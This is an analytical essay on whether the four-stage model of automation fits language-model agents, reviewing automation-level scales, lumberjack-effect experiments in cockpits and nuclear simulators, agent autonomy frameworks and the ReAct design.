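# Do the four stages of automation survive in language-model agents?

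## The four stages of automation and the loop of a language-model agent

The four-stage model of automation comes from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. It divides the work that a machine can take over from a person into four functions, or stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. Researchers have since applied it in aviation, process control and medicine.

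A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that generates text, works through a task by requesting operations, such as a web search or a file edit, that other software runs. The agent searches, interprets what it finds, chooses what to do and does it. These steps seem to match the four stages in order, but the agent repeats them in a cycle, and a single stretch of its output can contain an interpretation, a choice and the request that carries out the choice. Whether the stages still mark real divisions inside such a system is an open question. The answer matters most to the supervisor, the person responsible for the agent's work, who may inspect, approve, interrupt or take over. For example, a supervisor can let an agent research freely but decide nothing only if research and decision can be separated.

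### The stages and their levels

Information acquisition means sensing, searching for, filtering and registering data. Information analysis means combining the data into an assessment, inference or prediction. Decision selection means choosing among possible actions, and action implementation means carrying out the chosen one.

A hospital can automate any or all of the four stages. A monitor alerts staff to abnormal symptoms (acquisition), a program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis (analysis), the same program or another recommends a treatment (decision), and an infusion pump delivers the drug (implementation). A physician may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis, or a physician's own diagnosis may trigger an automatic choice of treatment. For this reason, researchers who apply the model describe the levels of automation at different stages as "quasi-independent".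 The designer can freely choose who or what performs each stage, but the quality of a later stage still depends on the earlier ones. If the monitor misses a symptom, the diagnosis suffers whether a physician or a program makes it.

Each stage has a level of automation: how much of it the machine does, from nothing to everything. The best-known scale of levels is older than the four stages. Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment, and Parasuraman and colleagues took it over as a ten-point scale for decisions:

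1. The person makes every decision without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
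9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
10. The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person.

Steps 2 to 4 concern only the choice. From step 5 upwards the computer also carries out the choice, and steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale therefore combines decision selection with action implementation, and it leaves out how the machine gathered and interpreted its data. Parasuraman and colleagues extended levels to those earlier functions, so a full description of a system is a profile with one level for each stage. A hospital ward might have fully automatic alerts, a program that lists three possible diagnoses, a physician who picks the treatment and a pump that delivers the dose by itself.

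### Choosing a profile

The design procedure starts with a provisional choice of stage and level. The designer then estimates how this choice will affect the people who work with the system, in terms of mental workload, situation awareness (knowing the system's current state, what it means and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. If the estimate looks bad, the designer tries another level. The designer considers the secondary criteria only once the estimate is acceptable. These are chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

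Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, collect cases that show why the human headings come first. Flight management computers reduce the pilot's work in level flight, when there is already little to do, and add programming tasks during the approach to landing, when pilots are busiest. Operators who trust a machine tend to turn their attention elsewhere, especially when they have other tasks. Pilots' handling skills may decline with long use of the autopilot, and some pilots switch it off to keep in practice.

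Their most telling case on situation awareness is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating the position from speed and heading. The electronic chart kept showing the ship on its intended course. For more than 24 hours the crew followed the chart and missed the lights on shore and the changing colour of the water, until the ship ran aground many miles off its route. In terms of the four stages, acquisition had failed, and the automated analysis hid the failure because the chart showed a single combined position without indicating how good the underlying data were.

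The secondary criteria matter mainly for the later stages. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high levels of automation for acquisition and analysis if the system proved reliable. For decisions, they recommended a high level only where the risk was low. For riskier decisions, the computer should at most suggest an option, which is step 4 on the ten-point scale. Later experiments tested that advice by studying the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

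### What the model's authors conceded

Parasuraman and colleagues described the four stages as a gross simplification of human information processing. In most tasks, they wrote, the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and they can also be seen as coordinated in cycles of perception and action rather than in a strict sequence from stimulus to response. They wanted a structure that would be useful in design, not a theory of the mind.

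Lee and Seppelt describe such a cycle in manual control, where perception directly supports control and the operator's actions guide perception. A driver turns the wheel, feels and sees the result, and turns it again. When a machine takes over the steering, the driver stops taking part in that cycle and watches.

Given these concessions, an agent whose stages overlap or repeat does not refute the model, since a human pilot's stages do the same. Agents are harder to fit to the model because they lack built-in stage boundaries, the points at which one stage hands its result to the next. In older automation, these boundaries often came with the equipment. Engineers specified a sensor, an algorithm and an actuator as separate parts connected by wires, and a designer could leave out the actuator. In a language-model agent, one component interprets the data, chooses what to do, and writes the requests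 for both data and action, so a developer has to build any boundary between the stages.

### From prompt to tool call to result

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to find out why a customer's order is late and fix the problem. The harness, the program around the model, combines this request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, including what each tool does and what inputs it needs, and passes the whole text to the model. The model generates a continuation, which may contain written reasoning followed by a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for a program outside the model to run a search, command or other operation. Here the call is for the customer's record in the order database. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of definitions and measures, defines a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. The generated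 text by itself changes nothing in the database or elsewhere.

The harness reads the call, checks it against the current permissions, runs the query, and adds the result to the text. It then passes the longer text back to the model. On this second pass, the model requests the courier's tracking history. On the third, it writes that the courier last scanned the parcel nine days ago and has probably lost it, and in the same output it requests a replacement order, which the harness places. On the fourth pass, the model writes a message to the manager with no tool call, and the harness stops.

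This cycle is the agent loop. The blog post *LLM-based Agents*, by januverma, describes an agent as a model that chooses actions, together with tools, memory and a program that repeats the loop until the task is complete or a stopping condition applies. ReAct, an early and widely copied pattern, follows this cycle by having the model alternate written reasoning with tool calls.

*PC-Agent* (2025), which describes a system for operating a desktop computer, shows especially clearly how work is divided between the model and the surrounding code. At each step, a perception module supplies an observation of the screen. A component called the Decision Agent combines this with the current subtask, notes on progress and comments on earlier steps, then generates an "inner monologue" followed by an action decision. Ordinary code converts the decision into one of eight operations, including *click*,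 *type*, *scroll* and *stop*, and operates the mouse and keyboard. Separate software therefore handles perception and implementation, while the model generates the monologue and the decision together.

The same sorting works, up to a point, for the shop agent:

| Stage | In the hospital | In the shop agent | Who or what does it in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | A monitor flags abnormal symptoms | Order record and tracking history | The model chooses the query, the harness runs it |
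| Information analysis | A program combines symptoms into a diagnosis | "The parcel is probably lost" | The model |
| Decision selection | A program recommends a treatment | Replacement rather than refund | The model |
| Action implementation | A pump delivers the drug | A new order goes to the warehouse | The model writes the call, the harness runs it |

The first and last rows have nearly the same entry in the right-hand column because a query that reads a record and a call that spends money are both tool calls, which the harness runs through the same mechanism. The loop itself doesn't distinguish between them, but a developer can configure the harness to treat them differently, based on the tool or its input.

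### Three tests of separability

An agent's stages are separable if an observer can assign each step to a stage, a designer can set each stage's level of automation without changing the others, and a person or an automated rule can check one stage's result before the next stage begins. The shop agent can meet or fail each of these conditions, depending on details its user might never notice.

The query to the order database clearly acquires information, and the call that places the new order clearly implements an action. But suppose the model receives the tracking history and, without commenting on it, requests a search of the warehouse for another copy of the item. The search acquires information, but it also presupposes an assessment (the parcel is lost) and suggests a decision (replace it). An observer reading the log could file this one step under three stages, so the assignment test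 fails.

**Setting.** A designer who removes the order-placing tool has set action implementation to manual. The agent still looks up the record, concludes that the parcel is lost and recommends a replacement, which the manager then orders. The levels of the other stages have not changed, so the agent passes. The test concerns levels, not the quality of results. If the designer limits the agent to five searches, its conclusions may get worse, but it still draws them by itself.

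Decision selection is a harder case because the model must choose the next call on every pass through the loop. If the designer reserves all choices for the manager, the manager must also choose which database to query and which page to open, so acquisition becomes less automated along with decision selection. A fixed sensor didn't raise this difficulty, because nobody had to decide each time what it should measure. The test can still work for agents if we separate decisions about the order (replace or refund) from decisions about the agent's next step, leaving the first to the manager and the second to the agent. Much depends on whether that distinction holds up in practice.

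**Inspection.** The harness can pause before placing the replacement order and show the manager the item, address and price, so that the manager can inspect the decision before it takes effect. A rule can also check the order, for instance by refusing any above a set sum. In the run described above, the harness did not pause. The model produced the assessment and the call in one output, and the harness ran the call at once, so the manager could read that the parcel was "probably lost" only after the replacement order had gone out.

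A pause at the tool call solves only part of the problem. It shows the manager a proposed order, which is the result of decision selection, but the assessment behind the proposal may sit in a log that the manager never opens, or the model may never have written it down. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were in much the same position, since they could see the product of a later stage on the screen but not the earlier stage. So an agent can pass at one stage boundary and fail at another, and a verdict of "separable" is incomplete unless it specifies the boundary.

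### The stages in recent work on agents

Writers on language-model agents have borrowed from the 2000 model, or from similar schemes, but disagree on where to divide the stages. SAS's *Introducing the AI Agents Life Cycle* (2025), a software vendor's paper, divides an agent's work into perception, cognition, decision and action, which is close to the 2000 division under other names. In its card-fraud example, the system captures the amount, place, time and device when a customer pays, and prepares them for analysis. The stages fit this example well because a payment can pass through them once and in order. They are harder to apply to a loop that returns for more data after each interpretation.

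*Beyond Static Responses* (2025), on agents in social science research, uses John Boyd's cycle instead. Boyd, a military strategist, divided decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the results of each action feeding the next observation. In the paper, agents at each successive level take part more deeply in this cycle, and a plain language model, which only answers prompts, belongs to the "act" phase. The 2000 model has nearly the same four headings, but under it this most familiar use of a language model would usually count as analysis, or at most as a suggested decision, because any action is left to the person who reads the answer.

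*Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* uses a third arrangement. It groups retrieval with reasoning and reflection, as research that aims to improve decision-making, and groups tools with robots and action models. But an agent commonly fetches a document by calling a tool, so the same step falls into both categories. The survey notes that retrieval enables tool use and that reasoning benefits every category. This overlap does no harm when the categories only organize the literature, but it is the main problem for someone who wants to automate one part and not another.

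The idea of a profile has fared better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) observes that one system can work at different levels on different steps. It may work at level 10 when completing an action the user has chosen, then at level 4 when suggesting an insight from the data. The survey also found that designers often skip the procedure that the levels were meant to serve. Many systems automated a whole data analysis, but none of the studies of those systems had investigated what users wanted automated. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites the four functions, each with its own possible levels, along with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that high automation can coexist with high human control. From these it derives three separate questions for anyone organising research with AI: who does which work,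 how far the machine does it, and who has control.

Developers can build boundaries into an agent. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) presents AnalysisAgent, which installs a code-analysis tool and runs it on a software project. Many agents leave the order of work to the model, but AnalysisAgent goes through four fixed stages: it prepares an isolated software environment, sets up the tool, sets up the project and runs the analysis. In the environment stage, the harness accepts only two operations, reading a file and writing one. Between stages, a separate language-model query summarizes the work so far, and the summary goes into the next prompt. A person or a rule could check this summary before the next stage begins. Unlike the four stages of automation, these stages are phases of a job, and within each one the model may read, interpret, choose and act as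 freely as the permitted operations allow. The design is therefore good evidence that a harness can enforce a boundary between phases, but it doesn't show that a harness can enforce one between analysis and decision.

### One scale instead of four

Much of the recent literature keeps the ten-point scale and drops the stages. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) uses the ten levels to classify systems for exploring data, and found five of the levels in use. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) sorts work with generative AI on its own ten-step scale, where human approval, human veto and requirements for the machine to inform the human appear in much the same order as on the 1978 scale.

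Frameworks for governing agents tend to do the same with fewer steps. Lassiter and Bent tabulate four scales of agent autonomy, each a single column. One measures how much of the work the agent can do without oversight, another classifies agents by role (from tool to expert and beyond), and two are based on what is left to the human. The scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has four levels: the system only recommends, acts with approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. These correspond roughly to steps 4, 5, 6 and 10 of the old scale. They describe the last moment before an action in some detail but omit the search and reasoning that led to it.

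Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy regardless of what the agent is capable of, and they propose that an independent body certify it. One fair reason for using a single scale is that a certificate needs a short label.

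*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the 2000 model as part of the history of graduated automation and then rates autonomy on these five levels. It also scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions are reversible, so it recovers some of what the single scale leaves out. But the final output is again one tier. Any score of 3 makes an agent high-risk, and so does the top level of autonomy. A research agent that runs without its user and can only read is high-risk because of its autonomy. A payment agent that has full authority over transactions but waits for approval in risky cases is high-risk because of its authority to act. The two agents share a tier, even though a supervisor should check the research agent's sources and inferences and the payment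 agent's payments.

An agent can move up a single scale of autonomy while one of the four stages becomes less automated. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of allowed autonomy, A1 to A5. At A1, an agent carries out bounded tasks when a person explicitly invokes it. At A2, it produces recommendations, analyses or proposed steps, and people do all the execution. Going from A1 to A2 therefore automates less of action implementation and more of analysis and decision, so it would be misleading to read the levels as amounts of automation. The order may still be sound for what the scale measures, which is how much accountability an organisation will accept.

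An illustration by Feng and colleagues counters the one remaining defence of the single scale. That defence is that the stages of a language-model agent can't be separated, so their levels rise and fall together and one number is enough. In the illustration, a user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At the collaborator level, the user has the agent read and summarise reports but keeps the hypotheses and the analysis of datasets. This is a sketch and not a working system, but nothing in it looks hard to arrange. If the user gathered the reports and the agent analysed the data instead, the label would stay the same, but the user would have to worry about what the agent concluded rather than what it failed to read.

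## What automated decisions cost operators in cockpits and control rooms

Which stage a machine takes over affects what its user has to worry about, and researchers in aviation and process control have tried to measure the difference. Since the early 1990s they have given people the same task with different amounts of automation, and many then made the automation fail. They often expected that people who had more automation would do worse when it failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

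*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a navigation aid for surgeons ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). While the aid works, a surgeon with a highly automated version should work faster, more accurately and with less effort than one with a simpler version. When the aid fails or makes an error, the surgeon with the highly automated version should do worse. The proposed reason is that people using a more capable machine attend to other things and lose situation awareness.

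### Eighteen experiments, ranked

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, by three of these researchers and a colleague. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it automates the same stage to a higher level, a later stage, or more stages.

This rule can't rank every pair of systems. For example, one program might diagnose a patient fully automatically and stop there, while another leaves the diagnosis to the physician and lists a few possible treatments. The first has a higher level of automation than the second but at an earlier stage, so the rule can't determine which is more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair, so the researchers could rank the conditions in all of them.

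They then grouped the results into a few broad categories. Return-to-manual performance covered only cases where the automation failed completely and people had to take back a task it had been doing reliably. Situation awareness included answers to direct questions about the system's state, as well as errors that suggested a lack of awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used ranks for the results too. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by performance, giving two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant (p < .05). They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when more automation always goes with better performance, to −1, when it always goes with worse performance.

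Tau compares the conditions in pairs. With ties allowed, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition did better, D is the number in which it did worse, A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B is the number that differ in performance.

For example, an experiment might find that performance is significantly better with high automation than with low or medium automation, which do not differ significantly from each other. The automation ranks are then 1, 2 and 3, and the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Of the three pairs of conditions, low against high and medium against high both favour more automation, so C is 2 and D is 0. All three pairs differ in automation (A = 3), but only two differ in performance (B = 2). Tau is therefore 2/√6, or about .82. This value recurs in the results of the 18 experiments,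 both as a positive and as a negative.

The calculation doesn't use the size of the difference. If high automation cut errors and the difference was significant, tau is .82 whether errors fell by 3 per cent or by half. If errors fell by half but the experiment had too few participants for the difference to reach significance, tau is 0. An experiment with two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1. A tau of −.34 for return-to-manual performance therefore means that significant differences between conditions tended to run against the more automated ones, not that people lost a third of their performance.

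For each measure, the researchers averaged the taus of all the experiments that supplied one:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance on the main task | 9 | −.34 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +.29 |
| Return-to-manual performance on a second task | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 |
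| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

The benefit of automation in routine work is the best-supported result. Only one of the 16 experiments showed the opposite, and three showed no relation. The harm after a breakdown is less consistent, since five of the nine correlations (tau) are clearly negative and the rest are zero, close to zero or positive. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The average effect on workload was not quite significant, and in two experiments people reported a much higher workload with more automation.

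The researchers concluded that any amount of automation has a drawback. In the combined data, each increase in automation seemed to raise the risk that operators would perform worse when they returned to manual control. Earlier studies had suggested that a medium level would keep operators involved and still give them most of the benefit.

### A boundary that rests on two experiments

The participants' experience, the number of simultaneous tasks and the display design had no detectable effect on the strength of the trade-off, but the stage of automation seemed to matter. Six experiments compared conditions ranging from automation that supported analysis to automation that supported the choice of action. Their reported average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 for the full set of experiments.

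They took this as evidence of a critical boundary between information analysis and decision selection. They explain it by the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. An operator who chooses each action has to think about the state of the system, and so knows that state when the automation stops. When the machine chooses, the operator loses this reason to think about the system. The resulting design rule is to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

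The −.90 is based on very little data. As far as the published table of results shows, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, which is how well people did when they had to go back to doing the task by hand. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both and reported them in 2011 and 2012. Their taus are −1 and −.82, which average −.91, close to the reported figure. The other four experiments supplied routine results, and some also supplied results on workload, situation awareness or a second task. The reported routine figure of .68 is also slightly off, since the six taus in the table average .74.

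The result for the full set also depends heavily on these two experiments. Without them, the other seven return-to-manual taus average about −.17, which a t-test like the one the researchers used would not distinguish from zero. So comparing −.90 with −.34 means comparing two experiments by one team with a group of nine that includes the same two. The researchers found the pattern after the fact, while searching for moderating factors. The two experiments are reasonable evidence that people can lose a great deal when they hand over decisions and the machine then breaks down, but they can't establish that the loss begins at this boundary across aviation, medicine and process control.

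### Pilots, ice and wrong advice

One of the other four experiments tested the boundary more directly, with professional pilots and an aid that was sometimes wrong. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the aircraft icing project that included this experiment. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but pilots have few good ways of detecting it. In a survey of regional airline pilots, 93 per cent of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on looking for it. They cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they may not see the wings well either. The project team wanted a system that would infer from the aircraft's behaviour where the ice was and how badly it affected control.

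The team then had to decide what to show the pilot. A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the pilot to choose the response. A command display recommends a response, so the pilot doesn't have to work one out from the diagnosis. Of the four stages, the status display automates information analysis, and the command display also automates decision selection, up to the level of suggesting one option. The pilot moves the controls with either display.

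Twenty-seven commercial pilots took part, nine with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with no aid. Each flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced airframe. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. The experimenters varied the aid's accuracy, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was in use.

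Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 per cent of cases. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18 per cent when its information was right and 89 per cent when it was wrong. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time in the experiment, which gives a weighted average stall rate of about 39 per cent, worse than with no aid. If the two rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even. They would probably change, though, because pilots who learn that an aid is usually right tend to check it less.

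Those percentages combine the two displays. The full report of the experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compares them. With either display, performance was better than the baseline when the information was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance particularly with command displays, and also in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid.

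Bragg and colleagues draw a more qualified conclusion from the same data, that a command display may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall. When there is more time, or a wrong action would have very severe consequences, they prefer the status display. This agrees with the advice Parasuraman and colleagues gave for air traffic control in 2000, to automate risky decisions less than analysis, but it adds time pressure as a reason to automate decisions.

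The experiment is a clear example of stages that a designer can set separately. The team raised the automation of decision selection from nothing to a single suggestion, left implementation with the pilot, and could then measure the harm from the change. It is less clear why the change did so much harm. The command display gave pilots a recommended response without the ice location the system had based it on, so they lost both the choice of action and the chance to inspect the analysis behind it. A display that showed both the location and the recommendation might have helped them notice when one was wrong. The experiment had no such display, so the extra harm could come from automating the decision or from hiding the analysis.

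Wrong advice is also a different kind of failure from the one in the meta-analysis, where the automation breaks down and the operator has to take over the task. The icing aid kept working but misled the pilot, so the experiment contributed only a routine performance value to the summary. The best test of the proposed boundary with professional operators therefore adds nothing to the −.90 that is supposed to demonstrate it.

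### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that most participants in the 18 experiments were students and identifies four experiments with other participants. In one, military personnel with no expertise in the task planned routes for drones, and their routine performance worsened with more automation (a tau of −.82). In another, active-duty personnel worked on futuristic scenarios that overlapped with their expertise, and automation made no significant difference. For air traffic controllers, all six measures were zero. For pilots in the icing experiment, routine performance improved with more automation (a tau of +1). Of the four experiments, only the one with controllers gave a return-to-manual result, so the meta-analysis had one test of whether automation harmed professionals' performance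 after a breakdown, and it found no harm.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the ranking may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they doubt that it helps designers much with complex work. Four mixed results, mostly on routine performance, can't establish that professionals avoid the lumberjack effect, but they show how little anyone knew about professionals when the meta-analysis appeared.

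In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the prediction on data from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out procedures with a computerised procedure system, in a manual condition and at three increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves closed again. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to isolate it by closing a separate block valve. The experimenters then introduced a disturbance, such as a leak, and later an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events involved the faulty relief system, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

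More automation did not significantly change how fast or how well the crews handled the stuck valve, and it did not reduce their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides for a 2018 talk, reports that in the same experiment the operators' own ratings of their cooperation with the automation, and of how far it left them out of the loop, varied significantly with the degree of automation, getting worse as it increased.

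Wickens and colleagues published a reply in 2020 with five objections. The most damaging is that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns a person whose aid stops working or gives wrong advice. An aid that helps people manage faults may well help them more at a higher degree of automation, as long as it doesn't fail itself. So a finding that automation did no harm in this situation is compatible with the lumberjack effect.

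The measure of situation awareness is also a problem. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been, and the experimenters scored how closely these ratings matched experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. They suspect that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. The two researchers later replied that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control, that pausing a simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, and that the meta-analysis had itself counted operators' errors as signs of poor awareness. Their reply justifies using the questionnaire, but the experiment still provides little evidence that automation improved the operators' knowledge of the plant's current state.

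In their reply, Wickens and colleagues also say they think the analysis should have given more weight to the operators' ratings, in which experienced crews said that higher automation left them more out of the loop. The defence is that the operators may have disliked the automation because it was new to them, and that the lumberjack effect is not a prediction about how people feel. The ratings are a reason to test whether operators perform worse when the aid itself fails, but they don't show that this happens.

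Another objection in the reply is that an experiment with only eight crews might have missed a real difference in performance. The two researchers answered with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. By their calculation, it had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and they again found no significant difference in response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Lack of statistical power is therefore not a good explanation of the null result, though the larger analysis doesn't answer the objection about what failed.

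The last objection is that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a claimed trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, so an experiment that measures only one can't show whether the trade-off occurred. The 2020 paper acknowledged this gap. But the two researchers had earlier listed the experiment's null result for performance as a routine value in their table, so even they hadn't settled how to classify the stuck valve.

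An earlier experiment in their slides comes closer to a complete test. Participants in a French nuclear simulator worked more efficiently with automated procedures in routine conditions, and automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. However, the experiment was very small, so it could easily have missed a real cost. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and were not required to use the procedure system.

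### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute about the valve depends partly on what "automation failure" means. The valve was part of the plant rather than the procedure system, but when it stuck open, the conditions for the next step no longer held and the system could not continue. An engineer could say that the automation worked as designed, while an operator relying on it could reasonably say that it had stopped helping.

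*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. It uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition, then sorts failures by cause. An elementary failure is an isolated fault in the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure arises in the connections between the automation and what it depends on. A sensor may send it false data, as happened on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 and in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, or two automatic systems may work against each other. A third category covers breakdowns between people and automation caused by poor design, such as a mode that the operator can't see.

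Under this classification, the stuck valve and the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, which began with a lost satellite signal, are probably both systemic failures. The icing aid's wrong advice is harder to classify, because misleading support can come from a software fault or from a design that doesn't show how uncertain the advice is.

The paper drew fifteen commentaries, which disagreed mainly about what a classification should be for. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offer a complementary scheme based on the division of human performance into skills, rules and knowledge. They define automation failure from the operator's perspective, as anything that deprives operators of support or makes the automation behave wrongly. Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that human factors specialists should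 concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including cases where it performs as designed and the flight still ends badly. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) points out that it becomes harder to say what belongs to the automation as researchers widen the system under study to include sensors, training and organisations. She recommends working with several definitions.

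A wider definition makes the nuclear experiment more relevant, but the experiment still isn't a refutation. It suggests that a higher degree of automation need not make trained crews worse at handling a fault in the plant, which is part of what they train for. It doesn't show how the same crews would cope if the procedure system skipped a step or reported a closed valve as open.

The wider definition also exposes a weakness in the evidence for the lumberjack effect. In a typical laboratory experiment, the automation fails a fixed number of times, at random points in a single session and for no reason that participants could learn to recognise. Operators at work often know the conditions in which their equipment is unreliable and can watch it more closely then, so the experiments may overstate the harm from failures that operators can anticipate. Operators also meet failures far less often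 than participants do. People tend to miss the first failure of a reliable system and catch later ones more easily, so an experiment with many failures may understate the harm from a rare, unexpected one.

### Trouble with the levels themselves

The meta-analysis assumes that researchers can say which of two systems is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning report that people who work with automation have found this hard. Several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a fixed series of levels, then dropped them after trying them in training and operations. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automated. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling presented two well-known scales of automation and asked whether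 anyone found them useful, nobody did.

The choice of scale is only part of the problem. In a 1998 experiment with another nuclear simulator, specialists classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later returned to the data and tried to confirm the classification from records of how many automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in. They could justify almost any classification, depending on how they combined the counts. They concluded that in complex work the level of automation may be impossible to separate from the task.

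These are good objections to a single scale, but they are weaker against a profile, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether an autopilot is more automation than an automatic throttle. Jamieson and Skraaning consider profiles and fear that researchers would end up with a separate description for every system and no general predictions. The icing experiment shows that a narrower kind of prediction can still work. The experimenters needed to know only that one display gave just the analysis while the other also recommended an action, not how automated the cockpit was as a whole.

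This evidence supports using the boundary between analysis and decision as a rule of thumb for designers, but not as a law with a known effect size. If an aid can be wrong, designers have a reason to let it report its findings and leave the choice to the operator, provided there is time to choose. This advice rests on one experiment with nine pilots per display and two laboratory experiments by a single team, and no study of professionals has yet tested it with an aid that breaks down completely. An aid that only reports its analysis can still do harm. In the icing experiment, pilots who received only a wrong location for the ice also did worse than pilots who had no aid.

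## One question answered by a ReAct agent, step by step

In the icing experiment, the team could show pilots a diagnosis with or without a recommendation because the two were separate outputs. A language-model agent usually produces both in one stretch of text. This design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton University and Google. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting", which earlier work had mostly treated separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out intermediate steps before answering but didn't look anything up. In other systems, a model chose actions without reasoning in words about its goal. ReAct had one model alternate between reasoning and acting, so that its reasoning could guide the next search and the search results could correct its reasoning.

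### One policy for thoughts and tool calls

Yao and colleagues start from the standard description of an agent. At step t the agent has a context, which is everything it has observed and done so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action. The policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action in context c_t. An ordinary agent chooses its actions from a fixed set A, such as a few commands for searching Wikipedia.

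ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. Yao and colleagues call an action from L a thought. A thought has no effect outside the agent and returns no observation. It only lengthens the context, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), and the model conditions on it at every later step.

One policy therefore chooses whether to think or act and produces the content of both, so no component is dedicated to analysis or decisions. The formal description has one boundary, between L and A, because calls reach the outside world and thoughts don't. But this boundary doesn't separate any two of the four stages. L contains both analysis and decisions when the model writes them down, and A contains searches, which acquire information, along with any operations that change something.

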